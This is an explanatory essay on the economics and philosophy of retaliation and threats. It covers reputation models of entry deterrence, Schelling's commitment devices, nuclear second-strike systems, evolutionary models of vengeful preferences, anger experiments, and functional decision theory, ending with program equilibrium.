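The models also depend on entrants being unsure about the defender. A calculating defender who fights is imitating one who would fight anyway, and this works because entrants can't tell them apart. If it were common knowledge that every defender was calculating, Selten's argument would apply again. So calculation alone doesn't explain these fights, because entrants must also believe the defender might be someone who would fight with nothing to gain.

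A defender who fights back need not be angry. Kreps and Wilson mention a monopolist who enjoys being tough, but also one whose costs make fighting profitable. Milgrom and Roberts add that a firm may have committed itself in advance to fighting, or that its managers may have conflicting aims.

Fighting can also deter entrants when there is no real chance that the defender likes to fight. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, the defender and the first of two entrants both know that the defender dislikes fighting, but the defender is unsure whether the second entrant knows this. Fighting the first entrant lowers the defender's payoff by 0.2 but has an even chance of keeping the second one out, which would raise it by 1. On average, the defender gains 0.3 by fighting. The first entrant foresees this and stays out, even though it knows the defender dislikes fighting.

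The obvious source of such doubts among people is that some really are vengeful. If so, calm people benefit from living among them. The vengeful could be quite rare, since even a small doubt has a large effect when many challengers are still to come. But calm defenders can easily imitate vengeful ones in the models, because entrants judge a defender only by its moves. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and people who can read such signs are harder to fool.

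Reputation can also lead to long fights. Kreps and Wilson consider a single entrant who meets the defender repeatedly and may also be tough, meaning that it enters even when a fight is certain. A calculating player on either side then has a reputation to protect, and each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in. Once the fight is under way, each calculating player gains nothing on average by continuing, because the chance that the other gives in only just makes up for what it loses by holding out. This looks much like a feud, but it can continue without either side being angry.

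These models show that reputation can justify retaliation, but they show less well how often it does. Milgrom and Roberts point to shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors early in the twentieth century, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the aim was to deter later competitors. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a modeller could produce almost any behaviour in such a game by choosing the right initial doubt, and game theory doesn't establish which doubts people have.

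### After a first strike

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of a second strike, a nuclear attack in response to a nuclear attack. If the first strike has destroyed a country, its retaliation would kill millions of people without saving anyone, and there may be no later attacker to deter. Like B in the taking game, the survivors would then gain nothing by hitting back.

As in the taking game, an attacker need not be certain of retaliation to be deterred. If it gains *g* when there is no retaliation and loses *L* when there is, the attack isn't worth it once the probability of retaliation is above *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the attacker would lose 99 times as much from nuclear retaliation as it hoped to gain, the threshold is only 1%. A small chance that the survivors would strike back out of rage or obedience may therefore be enough to deter it. But a government can't convince its enemy that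 it would retaliate by fighting smaller nuclear wars first, and it may not want to rely on the enemy's guesses about the survivors.

The alternative is to settle the response before the attack. Trockel applies this to the chain-store game by having the chain choose its response before it learns whether the rival has entered, while the rival doesn't know what the chain has chosen. In one equilibrium, the chain chooses a price war and the rival stays out, even though both sides' payoffs are known. Trockel considers the new order of moves harmless because the chain's choice matters only if the rival enters. But the new order also stops the chain from reconsidering after an actual entry, and the threat was not credible in the original game because the chain could reconsider.

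### The advantage of having no choice

Schelling's best-known argument is that giving up a choice can be an advantage. He wrote that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price, plus the forfeit, would cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

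B can do the same in the taking game. Suppose that before A moves, B promises to pay a bystander 2 units if A takes something and B doesn't hit back. B would then lose 6 units in total by letting a theft go, but only 5 by hitting back, so B would hit back. A sees this and takes nothing, so B loses nothing and is better off for having made one of its own options worse.

Schelling noticed a weakness in this kind of commitment. Once A has taken the units, the bystander will get nothing if B hits back, and so should accept a small payment to release B from the promise. If A expects this deal, B's threat won't deter A. Schelling suggests making bets with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

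Another method is to hand the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling mentions extortionists who employ sadists to collect their money, and governments that give authority to a commander known to be willing to act. He describes proposals to give European governments nuclear weapons in similar terms, because an enemy might think those governments more likely than the United States to retaliate in some situations. But if the person or government chosen acts out of hatred or anger, a calm person who delegates the decision is still relying on someone else's emotion.

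Someone can also force an opponent to make the last decision. Schelling cites Japanese railway workers who sat on the tracks during a 1957 strike, leaving the drivers to choose between stopping and killing them. He suggests that a driver could respond by setting the train to move slowly and climbing down from the cab in view of the strikers. The strikers could counter this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if the driver learned of it while he could still stop the train.

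### Machines and sealed orders

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Blair (1993) described a test of it on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what seemed to be an ordinary exercise. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* explains that officials had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected an attack, it tried to contact political and military leaders, and if it couldn't reach them, it moved on to retaliation.

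According to ABC News, Perimeter was not fully automatic, and the Soviets had considered but rejected a system that would have left the whole decision to a computer. Blair had earlier written that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically. The ABC account is probably more accurate, because one of the people who built Perimeter had spoken about it by then.

Leaders can also write their orders in advance. A new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else reads the letters unless that happens, so their contents can't affect whether anyone attacks. A prime minister who cares only about consequences therefore has no more reason to order retaliation than a survivor would have to carry it out. A written order works as a commitment only if the potential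 attacker can find out its contents.

Perimeter had the same problem. It could retaliate, but it couldn't deter the United States, which didn't know it existed. Governments still have a reason for secrecy because, as Schelling notes, the evidence that would prove a threat is real may also help the enemy defeat it. Stationing troops in a disputed area, for instance, shows that a country will fight there, but it also shows the enemy where to aim.

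### Accidents and failed threats

Someone who can't call off a threat has to carry it out even when it has failed. It may fail because the attacker hadn't heard of it, didn't believe it or couldn't stop. Suppose that deterring an attack is worth 1 to the defender, suffering one without retaliating is worth 0, and retaliating after one is worth −20. If 10% of threats fail, threatening certain retaliation is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, which is worse than making no threat.

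Schelling's solution is to threaten a chance of retaliation. If attackers would gain 1 from an unpunished attack and lose 9 from a punished one, a chance of retaliation just above 10% is enough to deter them. The threat is then worth about 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.7. This assumes that a weaker threat is no more likely to fail. Schelling recognises that this is a special case, since some attackers will risk a 10% chance of retaliation but not certain retaliation.

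Retaliation can also happen by mistake when nobody has attacked, just as a guard dog may bite someone who isn't trespassing. An automatic system with a one in a thousand chance of firing by mistake each year has almost a 5% chance of doing so within 50 years. But assured retaliation can also prevent leaders from launching missiles because of a false alarm. ABC News reports that Perimeter was meant to give Soviet leaders time to think. If they knew that their country would retaliate even if they died, they didn't have to launch at the first warning, which might have been caused by a flock of geese.

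Keeping people in the chain of command makes accidents less likely. It need not undermine deterrence, because even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack when the damage would be enormous. But those people would have to decide whether to retaliate after the threat had failed, and they would need a motive to launch, such as obedience or anger.

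## Does a taste for revenge make threats believable?

In 1987 two economists proposed that emotions can bind people from within, as bets, delegates and machines do from outside. Jack Hirshleifer made this case in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considered problems that people can solve only by committing themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive, and argued that the right tastes can commit them. For example, a blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing, but other people can trust someone who is known to blush.

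Anger could make threats believable, as blushing does for promises. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace this idea back to Schelling and illustrate it with the sale of a house. A buyer makes a very low offer, and the seller flies into a rage, demands the full price and storms out. The buyer can exploit a calm seller, who would rather accept a poor price than lose the sale, but a seller too angry to care about losing it may get more. Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that natural selection had shaped rage, love and other passions to work in this way.

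### The taking game with an angry player

The taking game shows what the taste does. Let *v* be the value that B puts on hitting back for its own sake.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's material payoff | What the outcome is worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes, B lets it go | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| A takes, B hits back | −2 | −5 | −5 + *v* |

If *v* is more than 1, B prefers retaliating to doing nothing. A foresees this and refrains, because taking would now bring A −2. The threat is credible and the equilibrium is subgame perfect, even though the two never meet again. B ends up with 0 instead of −4 and never has to retaliate.

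For A to believe B's threat, B must want revenge for its own sake, because once A has taken something there is nothing left to deter. B also needs the means to hit back. In *Hold-up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009) studied investors whose partners can demand a bigger share once the money is spent. They found that an investor's wish for revenge protects the investment only if the investor controls the proceeds, and their experiment supported this.

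In theory, a taste for revenge on both sides can restrain fighting. *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2008) models two factions that fight repeatedly over a resource. The more destruction a faction has suffered, the more it values winning, though it gradually forgets old losses. If both factions can adjust to what has happened so far, each knows that attacking today will make the enemy fight harder later. They therefore hold back, sometimes so much that they fight less than factions with no wish for revenge would. This result depends on the factions looking ahead, which people in a rage may not do.

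### Could such a taste evolve?

A desire for revenge harms the people who have it unless it deters others, so natural selection would not obviously favour it. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. People in these models act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. A vengeful B therefore chooses according to the last column of the table, while B's number of descendants or imitators depends on the column before it. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) uses this approach to show that people who return harm when they can no longer prevent the damage can be more successful than people who don't.

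Much depends on whether others can tell who is vengeful. Suppose A can't, and so treats everyone alike. If fewer than two-thirds of the people A might meet are vengeful, A takes from all of them. The vengeful then get −5 and the calm get −4, so the taste for revenge becomes less common. If more than two-thirds are vengeful, A leaves everyone alone and both types get 0. But the vengeful still lose more than the calm whenever someone takes by mistake, so their share slowly falls below two-thirds, and then the taste dies out.

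Now suppose A recognises a vengeful person with probability *q* and takes from everyone except those A recognises as vengeful. Vengeful people get 0 when A recognises them and −5 when A doesn't, an average of −5(1 − *q*). Calm people always get −4. Vengeful people do better on average if 5(1 − *q*) is less than 4, which is true when *q* is above 1/5, so A can fail to recognise them in almost four cases out of five.

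The taste for revenge doesn't spread to everyone, though. If *q* is 1/2, it spreads until about four in five people have it. Beyond that point, even someone who looks calm is more than two-thirds likely to be vengeful, so A leaves everyone alone. Calm people are then as safe as vengeful ones, but they avoid the losses that come from retaliating when someone takes by mistake.

More general results also depend on whether people can observe each other's preferences. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that if nobody can, evolution can settle only on outcomes that are Nash equilibria of the material game. This doesn't quite rule out deterrence in the taking game, since in one Nash equilibrium A refrains from taking because B plans to hit back. But hitting back leaves B materially worse off, so even occasional mistakes by A are enough for evolution to eliminate B's plan over time.

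With Eddie Dekel, they showed in 2007 that if people always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, giving matched players the highest average payoff they could reach. Even a slight chance of seeing preferences can upset an inefficient equilibrium, because newcomers can cooperate when they happen to recognise each other and otherwise behave like everyone else. This holds even for a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing only their own strategy. That result assumes that any signal people receive fully reveals the other person's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if each signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium stays stable, however often people receive signals. People can nearly always see each other's faces, but a face is usually weak evidence of temper, so seeing faces often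 may do little to upset an inefficient equilibrium.

### Mimics

The figure of 1/5 assumes that A never mistakes a calm person for a vengeful one. But calm people would gain from looking dangerous. If a share *m* of them manage it, calm people average −4(1 − *m*), and the taste pays only if *q* is above (1 + 4*m*)/5. A also has to decide whether the signs are worth heeding, since some of the people who look vengeful are now bluffing. This is what happens if A recognises half of the vengeful:

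| Calm people who look vengeful | Vengeful share at which A starts to heed the signs | Average payoff of the vengeful, if A heeds them | Average payoff of the calm, if A heeds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| 10% | 29% | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| 30% | 55% | −2.5 | −2.8 |

If even a few calm people mimic the vengeful, a taste for revenge can't spread in a population that starts without it. While vengeful people are rare, most people who look vengeful are mimics, so A takes from everyone who looks vengeful. If calm people become as good at looking vengeful as the vengeful are, A learns nothing from appearances, and having the taste is only a disadvantage.

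Two economists at Santa Cruz, Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh, have worked on this problem at length. Friedman and Singh (2009), in *Equilibrium vengeance*, use a game in which one player can stay out, leaving both with 0, or trust a partner. The partner can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives the partner 2 and the truster −1. A cheated truster can then do the partner an amount of harm *h* at a cost of *c* per unit, and enjoys it to the extent of *v* ln *h*. The truster therefore chooses *h* to maximise

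−1 − *ch* + *v* ln *h*.

The best choice is *h* = *v*/*c*, which lowers the truster's payoff by *v*. A partner who cheats gets 2 − *v*/*c*, which is less than the 1 from cooperating if *v* is greater than *c*.

Friedman and Singh then add two kinds of error. Partners sometimes misjudge whether a truster is vengeful, and everyone sometimes does the opposite of what they intended. In their numerical example, *c* is 0.5, vengeful people spend 2 on revenge, partners misjudge 10% of people and 5% of moves are slips. If a few per cent of trusters are vengeful, there is an equilibrium in which only the vengeful try to trust, and partners cooperate with those who look vengeful. The vengeful get an average payoff of 0.42 and the calm −0.04. If more than 75% of trusters are vengeful, everyone trusts and partners cooperate with everyone. The calm average 0.86 and the vengeful 0.76, because the vengeful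 spend 2 every time a partner cheats by accident. Selection therefore favours the taste for revenge when it is fairly uncommon and works against it when it is very common.

The strength of the taste can also change over the long run. More vengeful people are easier to recognise but lose more with each act of revenge. Friedman and Singh suppose that partners misjudge a person with taste *v* with probability ½exp(−*kv*²), where a higher *k* means more accurate judgement. They look for states in which all surviving types do equally well and no other type would do better, and find exactly two over a wide range of conditions. In one, nobody is vengeful and nobody intentionally trusts anyone. In the other, vengeful and non-vengeful people coexist.

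If *k* and *c* are both 0.5 and 5% of moves are slips, their equations give a mixed population in which about 71% of people are vengeful and spend 1.4 on revenge when cheated. Partners misjudge about 19% of people. When a person looks calm, partners set out to cheat them only about 8% of the time. Both types average 0.75, compared with slightly less than 0 in the state without trust.

Friedman and Singh acknowledge two gaps in their model. The first is that a population without vengeful people has no obvious way to become vengeful, since a little vengefulness deters nobody. They suggest that the taste for revenge began in small groups, where a weak wish for it could add to the reasons people already have for punishing someone they will meet again. The second gap is mimicry by people who only appear vengeful. Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly that looks like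 the toxic monarch, and say it remains open for large populations without group structure.

In *Evolution and Negative Reciprocity*, Friedman and Singh propose that groups can help make threats of revenge believable, because outsiders may know a good deal about the reputation of a village or clan even when they know little about a member's temper. Revenge requires a sacrifice that each member would prefer to leave to others, so the group has to enforce it. In their model, the group expects members to sacrifice a certain amount to take revenge on outsiders who cheat them, and a member who falls short by *x* loses status worth *x*²/(2*a*), where *a* measures the group's tolerance. Members do best by sacrificing exactly *a* less than the norm. If the norm is 5 and *a* is 2, they sacrifice 3 and lose status worth 1, for a total loss of 4 instead of 5. Successful groups therefore set the norm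 higher than the sacrifice they want members to make.

This is a plausible answer to mimicry, but it changes the explanation. People in such a group take revenge partly to keep their standing, so a member with no taste for revenge might take it for that reason alone.

### Do people believe an angry face?

If anger commits people to carrying out their threats, others should take a threat more seriously when it comes with an angry face. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split one dollar, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything, so rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer but also costs the responder money.

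Before making an offer, proposers read a demand from the responder and watched a short film of her face, which was either angry or neutral. She was played by an actress. Some proposers read that she would accept nothing less than half, which is easy to believe because people often reject less than half. Others read that she insisted on 70%, which is harder to believe because she would have to turn down a half share and get nothing.

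The angry face raised the average offer when she demanded 70% but made no difference when she demanded half. Reed and DeScioli infer that the anger made a doubtful threat more credible, and did not just intimidate people or make them generous. This is a reasonable reading, but anger may also have made no difference to the demand for half because most proposers already intended to offer about that much.

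The experiment also can't show that anger is an honest signal, although its report concludes that it is. The actress had nothing to avenge and never had to choose whether to reject an offer. Proposers responded to a performance, so someone faking anger could get the same response. Testing whether the signal is honest would require checking whether people who look angry carry out more of their threats. Reed and DeScioli describe a similar check for promises, in which players who smiled more before a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more often.

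### Anger as a disappointed expectation

So far *v* has been a fixed trait, but even hot-tempered people are not angry all the time. Pierpaolo Battigalli, Martin Dufwenberg and Alec Smith developed a theory in which anger depends on what a person expected. Frustration is the gap between the payoff you expected and the best you can still hope for, or zero if there is no gap. A frustrated player then maximises

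own payoff − θ × frustration × the other player's payoff,

where θ measures how prone the player is to anger.

Suppose that B in the taking game expects A to refrain. B then expects a payoff of 0, but once A has taken, the best B can get is −4, so B's frustration is 4. Hitting back lowers A's payoff by 6, which is worth θ × 4 × 6, or 24θ, to B. It also lowers B's own payoff by 1, so B hits back if θ is above 1/24. If B expected A to take, B isn't frustrated and doesn't hit back, whatever θ is. When θ is above 1/24, there are therefore two possible equilibria, one in which A refrains and B would be angry enough to hit back if A took, and another in which A takes and B, having expected it, doesn't hit back.

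Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, use this to explain how words can make a threat credible. In one version of their game, the first player can share, which gives $7 to the first player and $13 to the second, or grab. After a grab, the second player can accept, which gives the first player $17 and the second $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If the second player threatens to punish a grab and knows that the first player believes the threat, the second player expects to receive $13. A grab would then cause a frustration of 10, the difference between the $13 expected and the $3 still available, and an irritable second player would punish.

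The threat can fail just as easily. If the second player expects the first to ignore it, a grab causes no frustration, and the second player won't retaliate. The theory explains how a threat could work but doesn't predict when one will.

Dufwenberg and colleagues ran such games with 294 people in 16 sessions. Participants played 20 rounds with changing partners, and in half of the sessions the second player could send a message. First players shared 41% of the time without messages and 58% with them. Slightly more than half of the messages were threats. In the basic game, the threats did better than other messages and the people who sent them punished more:

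| Message | First player shared | Second player punished after a grab |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 66% | 43% |
| Anything else | 46% | 18% |

These figures fit the theory, but the second column is weak evidence for it. Second players chose their own messages, so those already inclined to punish may have sent more of the threats. Over whole sessions, second players punished 30% of grabs whether or not they could send messages. But threats had prevented some grabs, so the players who faced one with messages may have differed from those who faced one without. The players' plans avoid this problem because everyone stated one. In the basic game, second players put their chance of punishing at an average of 38% without messages and 45% with them.

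First players overestimated the chance of punishment. With messages, they put it at 60% on average. In the version with $7 and $17, grabbing has a higher expected payoff than sharing unless that chance is above 10/17, or 59%. Sharing therefore just about made sense given what first players expected, but not given what second players really intended. Much of the deterrence in this experiment seems to have come from bluffing.

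Second players also punished much less often when punishing cost more. In the basic game without messages, they punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1 and 8% when it cost them $5. A taste for revenge that mostly disappears at $5 can make threats believable only when they cost little to carry out. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) also mentions a smaller experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson in which five threats were tested and only one was carried out.

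### A confusion between two games?

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) argue that Frank noticed something real but explained it with incoherent game theory. Frank held that emotions allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by keeping people from going back on threats and promises. According to Ross and Dumouchel, this commits him to the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, in which agents pursue their own interests but keep to cooperative plans even when breaking them would serve those interests better. Like the game theorist Ken Binmore, they hold that no consistent mathematics can describe such agents. If the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, it is contradictory to say that the player gives up a higher payoff to keep to a plan.

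The indirect evolutionary approach offers a consistent reply on Frank's behalf by separating material payoffs from what players want. A vengeful B prefers hitting back to letting the theft go, so B has no temptation to resist. Material payoffs matter only afterwards, when they determine whether people like B become more common.

Part of the criticism stands, because a vengeful B is no longer playing the original game. Ross and Dumouchel say that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. Friedman and Singh's work on groups supports this distinction. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and add a wish to punish anyone who defects while you cooperate. With *c* at 0.5 and victims willing to give up 2 for revenge, cooperating becomes the better choice whenever more than half of the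 other players cooperate. The material payoffs without punishment are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, but the players' wish for revenge has turned it into an assurance game.

Ross and Dumouchel also reject Frank's view that emotions are inner states. They regard emotions as social signals that belong to a culturally evolved code and help people settle which game they are playing. This works well when people share an interest in being understood, but less well for threats, because B would like A to think B vengeful whether or not it is true. A therefore needs some reason to believe the signal beyond knowing what it conventionally means. An inner state that B can't easily fake would provide that reason.

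### Revenge and the bomb

The boldest use of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) argue that people believe a destroyed country would launch a second strike, even though it could gain nothing by doing so, because everyone knows what revenge feels like. Without that knowledge, they write, "no one would find the threat of retaliatory strike credible". They think that revenge evolved because it deters, but that avengers strike for the pleasure they expect from it, which makes them frightening. On their account, a few soldiers stationed in an allied country can protect it because their deaths would enrage the country that sent them.

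The expectation of revenge probably adds to nuclear deterrence, but it is less likely that deterrence would collapse without it. McDermott and colleagues themselves say that leaders need not feel hatred if the policy has features of vengeance, such as being automatic and irreversible. Leaders could achieve that by giving up their own ability to call off retaliation. And since even a small chance of retaliation can deter a nuclear attack, the survivors' obedience to orders might deter one as well as their rage would.

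Their own example of Richard Nixon shows how hard it is to make threats believable by pretending to be out of control. Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted North Vietnam to believe that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected its leader to be begging for peace within two days. The plan does not appear to have worked, possibly because his opponents had no particular reason to take a calculated display of madness for the real thing.

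### A preference and a signal

None of these models of anger includes a feeling. In the taking game, B's anger is a number added to one outcome. Friedman and Singh describe it as the amount a person will give up to harm a cheat, and Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith as θ times the difference between two payoffs. A uses B's face, words or reputation to judge how likely B is to retaliate, and would still refrain from taking if B showed the same preference but felt nothing.

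Feelings might still explain how people come to have such preferences, or why their signals are hard to fake. Blushing, Frank's example, is informative because people can't start or stop it at will. But A is relying on B's lack of control over the signal, and a record of B's past behaviour that B couldn't alter could serve A just as well.

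## Can an agent commit itself to retaliate by reasoning or by code?

A bet or a machine binds B from outside, and a taste for revenge changes what B wants. B would need none of these if it could decide in advance to hit back and then stick to the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can do this. Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem in which the players are programs that can read each other's code.

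### Intending to retaliate

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only if it intends to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, a counterattack would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka argues that it would still be right to form the intention to retaliate. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but this one influences the enemy directly, and if it works the act never takes place. Yet he thinks a rational and good agent could not form it. To intend something rationally, you have to see sufficient reason to do it, and the nation has sufficient reason only to have the intention, not to carry it out. Unless its leaders were already vengeful, they would first have to corrupt themselves,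 for instance through a re-education programme that left them caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

The taking game raises the same problem without the moral question. B has good reason to intend to retaliate, but no reason to do it once A has taken something.

David Gauthier defended carrying out the threat to retaliate in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). According to MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier argued that intending to retaliate is rational because it brings the best expected results. Since nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, he concluded that retaliating must be rational too, even though it brings worse results at the time. His argument rests on the idea that people should choose the dispositions that serve them best and then act on them without reconsidering each act.

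MacIntosh reports a reply by Mark Vorobej that uses Gauthier's own test. The most useful disposition is retaliatory before an attack but forgiving after one. An agent who always adopts the most useful disposition would therefore stop being retaliatory as soon as deterrence failed, and an agent who foresees this can't sincerely intend to retaliate. Brams and Kilgour similarly objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees retaliation.

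The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, says that forming the intention to retaliate and later retaliating are two different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, supports this with a case in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational. But while it lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it is hard to believe that the usefulness of his madness makes this rational too.

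I think Lewis and Parfit have the stronger argument, but if hitting back would be irrational, B still needs something to make it do so. Lewis considers the suggestion that an intention must include a desire that would motivate the act. On that view, implanting the intention to retaliate would also implant a wish to retaliate. Retaliating would satisfy that wish but clash with everything else the person wanted. He also says that people who are ready to retaliate uselessly are vengeful, even if they became so for the good reason of protecting their country. MacIntosh thinks that it can be rational to change one's preferences when different ones would serve the present ones better, and that retaliation is then rational because the agent has come to prefer it. In the taking game, this amounts to giving B a *v* above 1, so the attempt to commit by reasoning alone has so far ended up relying on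 a taste for revenge.

### What Gauthier gave up

Gauthier later withdrew his defence of nuclear retaliation. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crop ripens later will help with the first harvest only if the other sincerely promises to help with the second. The other is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by keeping the promise. Gauthier thinks keeping it is still rational, because the farmer who keeps it does better than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone.

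Failed threats don't pass this test. If B threatens A and A takes anyway, hitting back leaves B with −5, but B would have had −4 without making the threat. Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a policy. Suppose B threatens ten people in turn, nine of them refrain and the last one takes. Hitting back leaves B with −5 overall, compared with −40 if B had never threatened anyone, so on Gauthier's view B should hit back even though there is nobody left to deter. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where B would lose more by hitting back than the whole policy could ever have gained.

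Parfit objects that past gains are no reason to accept a present loss. B keeps the benefit of the nine successful threats either way, and letting the tenth theft go saves 1 unit. His objection seems right if B is asking only what to do now. Gauthier's proposal is more persuasive as a description of the kind of agent it would have been good to be.

### Choosing a policy

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) contrasts its theory with causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act with the best consequences and treats everything the act can't cause as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that other people may have predicted the decision by modelling how the agent reasons. The prediction and the decision then go together, like the answers of two calculators working on the same sum. An agent who follows functional decision theory therefore compares what would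 happen if its way of deciding produced each possible answer, including what others would have predicted. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy for every situation it might face.

Suppose A predicts B's policy correctly with probability *r*, takes if it predicts that B will let it go, and refrains if it predicts that B will hit back. If B's policy is to hit back, A takes only when its prediction is wrong, and B averages −5(1 − *r*). If B's policy is to let it go, A takes only when its prediction is right, and B averages −4*r*. Hitting back is the better policy if 5(1 − *r*) < 4*r*, which means *r* > 5/9.

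| How often A predicts correctly | B's average if the policy is to hit back | B's average if the policy is to let it go |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| 56% (5/9) | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 75% | −1.25 | −3.0 |
| 90% | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| 100% | 0 | −4.0 |

This assumes that A acts on the prediction. If A starts out thinking both policies are equally likely, a prediction of retaliation raises A's confidence in retaliation only to *r*, and A will refrain only if *r* is above two-thirds. If A's predictions are right 60% of the time, A would take even after predicting retaliation.

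Suppose that *r* is 90% and A has taken. A causal reasoner compares −4 for doing nothing with −5 for retaliating and does nothing, because B can no longer change what A predicted. A follower of functional decision theory still compares the average payoffs of the two policies, −0.5 for retaliating and −3.6 for not, and retaliates, even though B can see that A predicted wrongly this time.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example about blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows functional decision theory refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and one of paying costs $1,000.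 If the error rate were above 0.1%, the victim would pay.

The best argument against causal reasoning is that causal reasoners would want to stop using it. With *r* at 90%, a causal B would give up as much as 3.1 units in advance for a device that forced B to hit back. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why B should need the device when B could hit back without it. They think a theory that advises its followers to replace it is unlikely to be the correct theory of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory gives this advice and still hold that hitting back would be irrational.

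The opposite objection is that functional decision theorists ignore what they can see. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be blackmailed again. People who refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz argues that this makes no difference to someone who already has been: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." William MacAskill's bomb case, retold in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, is more extreme. You can see a live bomb in the left-hand box, while taking the right-hand box means only a few hours of cleaning. A now-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she expected you to choose the right-hand box. Under functional decision theory, you take the left-hand box and burn to death, because a policy of taking it would almost always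 have spared you the cleaning.

The theory also has a technical gap. An agent that follows it has to ask what would happen if a fixed mathematical procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two camps are answering different questions. Causal decision theorists ask which act is best now, and functional decision theorists ask what it would have been best to commit to. This removes much of the conflict, and A only needs to know what B will do, not which camp deserves the word "rational". But reasoning can commit an agent to retaliate only if the agent accepts it. If Schwarz's argument convinces B after the theft, B will let it go, and if A knows this in advance, A will steal.

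Schwarz also points out that a causal reasoner with a vengeful streak would seldom face blackmail either. The earlier calculation for mimics supports him, giving the same threshold of 5/9 if A recognises a share *r* of vengeful people and mistakes a share 1 − *r* of calm people for vengeful. The policy of retaliating and the taste for revenge deter A equally well, but if A could not predict B, someone following functional decision theory would let the theft go, while someone with a strong enough taste for revenge would still hit back.

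### Programs that read each other

Prediction is easier when the players are computer programs. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input and then chooses a move. He called a Nash equilibrium of such a game a program equilibrium.

His simplest example is a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It compares the other player's program with itself, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Without a second round, no player can punish a defection after it happens, but the program can defect in response to one written into the other's code.

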